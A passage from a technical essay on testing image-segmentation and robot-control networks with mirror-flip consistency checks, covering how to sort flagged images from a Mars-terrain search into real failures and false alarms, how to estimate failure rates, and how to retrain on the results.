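Breaking a relation was therefore a modest predictor that the robot would also fail its task, and pooling the models and tasks may exaggerate even this link. The share of runs that broke a relation is a poor measure of the robots' performance, because Valle and colleagues set the thresholds at about the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of the distances in a preliminary analysis. Roughly 80%, 50% and 20% of distances would exceed these thresholds however well the robots moved.

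The relations were more useful for finding problems that the programmed checks did not cover. Two experts watched videos of both runs in a sample of 192 cases and described the failures. The programmed checks mostly caught unfinished tasks and actions in the wrong order, while the path comparisons also exposed collisions, unstable movements and inefficient routes. Adding an irrelevant object broke the relation most often in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task, even at the loosest threshold.

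A large difference between two robot paths does not prove an error, whereas a change in an image's predicted label after a flip does. A robot can reach an apple from the left in one run and from the right in the next, and both paths may be fine. The robot may also have good reason to give an extra object more room. Valle and colleagues therefore treat a broken relation as a potential fault. Differences between repeat runs of the same test would be a better basis for the threshold than percentiles.

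### Flipping a robot's view

None of the five relations uses a mirror image, but a flip check for a robot arm is possible. To create extra training data, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MirrorDuo*, worked out how the network's output should change when the images are flipped. In the camera's coordinates, moving the hand 5 centimetres left becomes moving it 5 centimetres right, and rotations around the vertical and forward axes reverse. Vertical and forward movements, rotations around the left-right axis, and the opening and closing of the gripper stay the same. The tester also has to mirror the arm's recorded position, because the network receives it as an input along with the images.

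This relation is less exact than the ones in chess. In a mirrored image, the robot's wrist appears on the wrong side, and the table's texture may be reversed too. Zhuang and colleagues trained robots on demonstrations from one side of a table and mirrored copies of them, then tested the robots on both sides. In one task, a method that also tried to make the network less sensitive to irrelevant visual details succeeded 95% of the time on the original side and 93% on the other. In a coffee-making task, the figures were 62% and 33%.

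Many of these networks are also diffusion models, which here turn random noise into a movement instead of an image. If the noise differs between runs, even a network with built-in mirror symmetry can respond to an image and its mirror image with movements that don't mirror each other. To remove this source of disagreement, the tester can save the noise from the first run and mirror it for the second.

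For a robot with two matching arms, the reflection must also swap the arms' roles, so the left arm's command becomes the right arm's mirrored command, as *EquiBim* (2026) explains for training. This works only if the task treats the arms alike. If the instruction is to hand over a cup with the right hand, the tester must also change "right" to "left".

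## Sorting flagged images into failures and false alarms

A search for low flip agreement returns more false alarms than random sampling, because it favours any image on which the network's two outputs disagree, whatever the reason. Suppose 100 of 1,000 random images show terrain on which the network really fails, with a flip agreement of about 0.45. Another 10 contain a glitch from the image generator that lowers the agreement to about 0.2. In a random sample, real failures outnumber glitches by ten to one. But the ten images with the lowest agreement all contain the glitch, and the search uses their settings to create new images.

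The similarity fitness only partly helps, because a strange image is also likely to be far from everything in the archive.

Someone has to look at the flagged images, which are those whose agreement falls below a cut-off the tester chose. A flagged image is a false alarm if the deployed network's output on the original image is acceptable, or if the image should not have been in the test.

### Images that do not belong in the test

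Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an image valid if a person who knows the subject can confidently give it one of the task's labels. They used five tools to generate images that fooled a classifier, then showed each image to two people. For house numbers, people judged an average of 81% of the images valid, but only 38% of the valid images still showed the digit that the tool assumed. For one tool, Sinvad, 90% of the house numbers were valid, but only 9% of those showed the assumed digit. In most cases, the classifier may have been correct and the tool wrong.

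*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* found similar problems with newer generators. These are its results for a diffusion model with the larger of two mutation sizes:

| Task | Classifier's training accuracy | Images that fooled the classifier | Valid | Valid and showing the intended object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99% | 87 | 35 | 12 (14%) |
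| House numbers | 95% | 95 | 22 | 4 (4%) |
| Small photographs | 86% | 87 | 54 | 37 (43%) |
| Teddy bears | 75% | 87 | 82 | 46 (53%) |
| Pizzas | 75% | 73 | 73 | 63 (86%) |

The valid images are those that both assessors accepted, so the counts exclude images on which they disagreed. Real failures made up a much smaller share for the two most accurate classifiers. This could be because diffusion models suit detailed photographs better than digits. But Riccio and Tonella also cite an earlier study of theirs in which images that fooled a good network were more likely to be invalid than those that fooled a poor one. A good network has fewer real failures, so a search may have to go further from normal images to fool it.

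Only some of these false alarms can occur in a flip check, because the check doesn't depend on what the generator was supposed to draw. Meaningless images can still cause false alarms.

Automatic filters remove some invalid images. Riccio and Tonella tried two autoencoder-based filters, which matched people's judgements 78% of the time. On everyday photographs, the filters accepted every image, including six that both assessors had rejected. They also rejected 46 black-and-white images of house numbers that people could read. The filters check whether an image has the same low-level features as the training data, so they can accept images that make no sense and reject ones that do.

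Long searches can also produce more invalid images. In *XMutant*, Chen, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) ran DeepJanus, which repeatedly makes random changes to a digit's shape, on handwritten digits. The share of its images that an autoencoder accepted as valid fell steeply, especially after 200 rounds. XMutant instead changes the parts of the digit that matter most to the network, so it needs fewer changes. Ten people judged about 90% of its images to be valid, and about 70% still showed the original digit. ORBIT changes the camera's position rather than the pixels, so distortions can't build up this way. A tester should still compare images from the first and last generations, in case the search has drifted towards unusual views of the simulated landscape, such as one from inside a rock.

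If several flagged images share such a problem, the best fix is to add a rule to the fitness function, like ORBIT's limit on sky, and run the search again. If the tester only deletes the images afterwards, the search time used to find them is still wasted.

### Features that the image generator added

A generator can also add a small flaw, such as an odd texture, to an otherwise realistic image. If the flaw makes the network's outputs inconsistent, the network has made a real mistake, but on a pattern that no camera on Mars would record. To find these flaws, a reviewer can compare each flagged image with the simulator's rendering and look for anything that appears in only one of them. The reviewer can also translate the rendering again with a separately trained generator. If the disagreement disappears, the first generator probably caused it.

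*Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that automates part of a similar comparison for a company that inspects power-grid equipment. The company adds artificial snow to photographs from South Korea to test how well its networks would work in Canada. Some of the resulting images are useless, such as a white-out in which even an expert could not see a fault. The tool calculates 13 measures of how much an image has changed and uses them to predict whether the change is acceptable. When the prediction is uncertain, a person decides, and the tool learns from the answer. Its average accuracy was 97%, and the human decisions accounted for 7.5 percentage points of that.

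The same method could compare renderings with their translations, but it might work less well. CycleGAN is supposed to change the colours and textures of the whole image, so measures based on individual pixels may not separate good translations from bad ones. The method also needs examples that people have already judged, and the study's comparisons with other methods used at least a quarter of each dataset for this.

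### Scenes with no single right answer

The proof that at least one of two conflicting outputs is wrong assumes a single correct output. On Mars, sand can gradually turn into soil, and dust can half cover bedrock. If experts would draw the boundary in different places, both of the network's masks may be acceptable.

To find these scenes, the tester can have two experts label the same image independently and calculate the mIoU between their masks. If the network's flip agreement is 0.68 and the experts' agreement is 0.7, there is little reason to call the network's disagreement a failure, but if the experts' agreement is 0.95, ambiguity in the image doesn't explain it.

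Reviewers also need an "Unsure" option, because without one they have to guess, and their guesses will be counted as failures or false alarms. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* reports the share of images that people mark as "Unsure", along with Fleiss' kappa, which measures how much more often reviewers agree than they would by chance.

Ambiguous scenes can still matter for safety. If nobody can tell from a photograph whether a patch is firm soil or loose sand, the rover should probably avoid it, whichever label the network outputs.

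### A few pixels of a rare class

The overlaps saved for each class show when a stray patch of a rare class has lowered the flip agreement. To check for other problems, the tester can remove very small patches from both masks and recalculate the agreement, but too high a size limit could also remove real objects. Suppose that the camera has a 45-degree field of view and produces images 513 pixels wide. A rock 30 centimetres across would cover about 300 pixels at a distance of 10 metres, but only about 30 at 30 metres. A limit of 20 pixels would remove stray specks and keep the rock at distances up to 30 metres, while a limit of 300 could remove the rock just beyond 10 metres.

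It is better to apply this filter when sorting the images before adding it to the fitness, because the reviewer can then check that the patches it removes are harmless. If they are, adding the filter to the fitness will stop the next search from collecting more of them.

### Errors only in the mirror image

If only the output on the mirror image is wrong, the network's output on the source image will match a person's label. A few such cases are normal, but if they make up most of the flagged images, the network probably handles mirrored images poorly in general, and the tester should reconsider the choice of transformation. The images are still worth keeping, because a correct output that changes when the image is flipped may also change when the camera moves slightly.

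### Disagreements that arise by chance

Randomness can also cause disagreement. Rehman and Izurieta (2025) dealt with this problem in *Testing convolutional neural network based deep learning systems* when looking for bugs in the code that trains a network. Training starts from random weights, so two runs on the same data produce slightly different networks. If someone trains one network on ordinary images and another on flipped ones, the two networks' outputs may differ even if the code has no bug.

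Rehman and Izurieta's solution, statistical metamorphic testing, compares groups of networks. They tested two programs that train networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. For each of seven transformations, including flips, they trained 30 networks on the original images and 30 on the transformed ones, then tested whether the two groups gave significantly different outputs.

For example, suppose 25 of the 30 original networks detect pneumonia in a patient's X-ray, and 23 of the 30 others detect it in the flipped X-ray. A chi-squared test gives a p-value of about 0.52, so a difference this large could easily arise by chance. If only 12 of the 30 others detected it, the p-value would be below 0.001.

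To evaluate the method, Rehman and Izurieta planted seven bugs in each program, and it detected six in both. The remaining bug caused an extreme case of consistent errors, because every trained network gave the same output for every image, so no transformation changed the output.

The significance level also affects the number of false alarms. The study used 0.05 and had 624 test images. If a tester ran a separate test on each image at that level, a program without bugs could still produce about 31 significant differences. A stricter level would reduce false alarms but miss more bugs.

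Training 60 networks for each transformation makes sense for finding a bug in the training code, but not for sorting images from a search. A single trained network normally gives the same output each time it processes an image, so a tester can instead repeat the comparison on ten slightly different renderings of a flagged scene. If the outputs for the rendering and its mirror image disagree in nine of the ten, the network has a problem with that kind of scene. If they disagree in only one, the original disagreement was probably a borderline decision.

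### From an archive to a list of failures

Attaoui and Pastore recommend grouping similar images, labelling a few from each group (perhaps five), and judging whether the errors are acceptable. They did not test this or any other sorting procedure.

1. **Group the flagged images.** To compare image generators, Attaoui and Pastore extracted features from the simulator's masks with ResNet50, compressed them with a method called UMAP, and used the DBSCAN algorithm to find groups with similar features. A tester who has no correct masks could try the network's predicted masks instead. It helps to combine the archives of several runs, since each archive contains only images that differ from one another. DBSCAN leaves isolated images out of its groups, so put these in a group of their own.

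2. **Choose five images at random from each group.** Do not pick the five with the lowest agreement, because they are the most likely to contain glitches. The flip searches in the ORBIT study produced 26 groups, which would mean labelling 130 images. At the rate for COCO photographs, that would take about 22 hours. The noise searches produced 123 groups, so the tester may have to adjust the grouping to keep the work manageable.

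3. **Label the images without looking at the predictions.** A reviewer who has seen the network's mask may be tempted to accept it. Mark any image that is unrealistic or ambiguous.

4. **Calculate the error on the source image.** Run the deployed network, not a retrained copy, and compare its output with the new label. If the error is small, record why the image was flagged, using the causes above.

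5. **Judge what the error could do.** Attaoui and Pastore give the example of a network that sees a rock where there is only sand, which merely causes a small detour. Missing a real rock could damage a wheel. But even false rocks can become dangerous if the network sees so many that the rover has no route left.

6. **Estimate how often the scene occurs in practice.** Attaoui and Pastore suggest that engineers may accept errors in rare scenes. The size of a group doesn't show how rare its scenes are, because the search deliberately looked for them. Use mission plans or existing photographs instead.

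People can often recognise a shared cause from five images. Riccio and Tonella cite a study by Attaoui and colleagues in which people identified the causes of a network's errors as well from sets of five images as from sets of 10 to 15. But five images are too few to measure what share of a group's images are real failures. If all five are false alarms, up to 45% of a large group could still be real failures, at 95% confidence.

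### How many of the flagged images are real failures

To estimate the share of real failures in the whole archive, the tester should label a random sample of the flagged images. If 56 out of 100 are real failures, the approximate 95% confidence interval is

$$0.56 \pm 1.96 \sqrt{\frac{0.56 \times 0.44}{100}} = 0.56 \pm 0.10,$$

or about 46% to 66%. For an archive with 740 flagged images, that means between about 340 and 490 real failures. Labelling 400 images would halve the width of the interval, while labelling only 25 would double it.

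The five images from each group can also provide an estimate, but the tester has to allow for the sizes of the groups. Here is an invented example:

| Group | Flagged images | Real failures among five | Estimated real failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandy slopes | 500 | 1 | 100 |
| Rocky ground | 100 | 4 | 80 |
| Long shadows | 140 | 5 | 140 |
| Total | 740 | 10 of 15 | 320 |

An estimated 320 out of 740 images, or 43%, are real failures. This is lower than the 67% rate among the labelled images (10 of 15) because most of the archive consists of sandy slopes, where real failures are less common. The estimate is very rough because each group has so few labels.

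### Why some unflagged images need labels too

Labelling the flagged images shows how many alarms are false, but not how many failures the check missed. In the earlier example of 1,000 images, 55 of the 100 source errors were consistent errors, all among the 920 unflagged images. If the tester labelled a random sample of 100 unflagged images, about six would probably be errors. The 95% confidence interval for the error rate would be roughly 3% to 12%, or about 25 to 115 missed errors. Even this imprecise estimate would show that the check may be missing as many errors as it finds.

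The unflagged images should come from random simulator settings, not from the archive. The tester can calculate the flip agreement of these new images and label a sample of those above the cut-off. Labelling some from below the cut-off as well lets the tester compare the two error rates.

### Ways to find the missed errors

A second transformation can expose errors that a flip misses. In Rehman and Izurieta's first program, when they compared only the label that most networks chose, no single transformation detected more than four of the seven bugs, and one detected none. Together, the seven transformations detected six. The second transformation should change something that the flip leaves unchanged. For example, if the network labels dark shadows as rock, it will probably also do so in the mirror image. A simulator that can move the sun could render the same ground with different shadows,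 and the correct mask would stay the same. This needs no labels, but the tester has to guess what might be causing the network's errors.

A second network is useful when the tester has no such guess. If two networks give different masks for the same image, at least one is wrong, even if each is perfectly consistent under flips. The second network should ideally have a different design and different training data. Two networks trained on AI4MARS may both have learned its labelling mistakes, and would then give the same wrong answer. Training another network also takes time, and the tester still has to find out which one is wrong.

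Some errors break a simple safety rule, which a tester can check without comparing two outputs. *RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) generates images that meet a rule's condition, then checks whether the network does what the rule requires. One rule is that a car must not accelerate if another vehicle is in the same lane and less than 10 metres ahead. A network that accelerates on both such an image and its mirror image passes the flip check but breaks this rule. The method depends on the generator drawing what the rule describes. An existing image generator, given only a description, drew some cars driving the wrong way and changed the camera's height, so the researchers trained it further on suitable driving images.

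Of these remedies, only labeling a small random set can reveal every kind of error and provide an estimate of how many remain. But random sampling is an inefficient way to find rare failures. If the network fails on 1% of images, a random set of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no failures. A sensible plan is to label the random set first, look at the consistent errors in it, and then choose a second transformation or a safety rule that would catch more errors like them.

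### Retraining on the archive

Retraining still needs labels, so Attaoui and Pastore advise first labelling every image in the archive by hand. They argue that this is cheaper than using new real photographs, because nobody has to collect images on Mars and the search has already selected images likely to cause failures. They suggest annotation tools and crowdsourcing to reduce the work.

The network's own predictions are a poor substitute for correct labels. The two predictions for a flagged image conflict, and averaging them may produce a third answer that is wrong. Even when the predictions agree and the image is not flagged, both may contain the same error.

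Since retraining on Mars images brought small gains, it makes sense to start by labelling the groups that contain dangerous failures instead of the whole archive. The tester should also keep some labelled images from each group out of the training data and use them after retraining to check whether the network has improved on that kind of scene or has only learned its training images.
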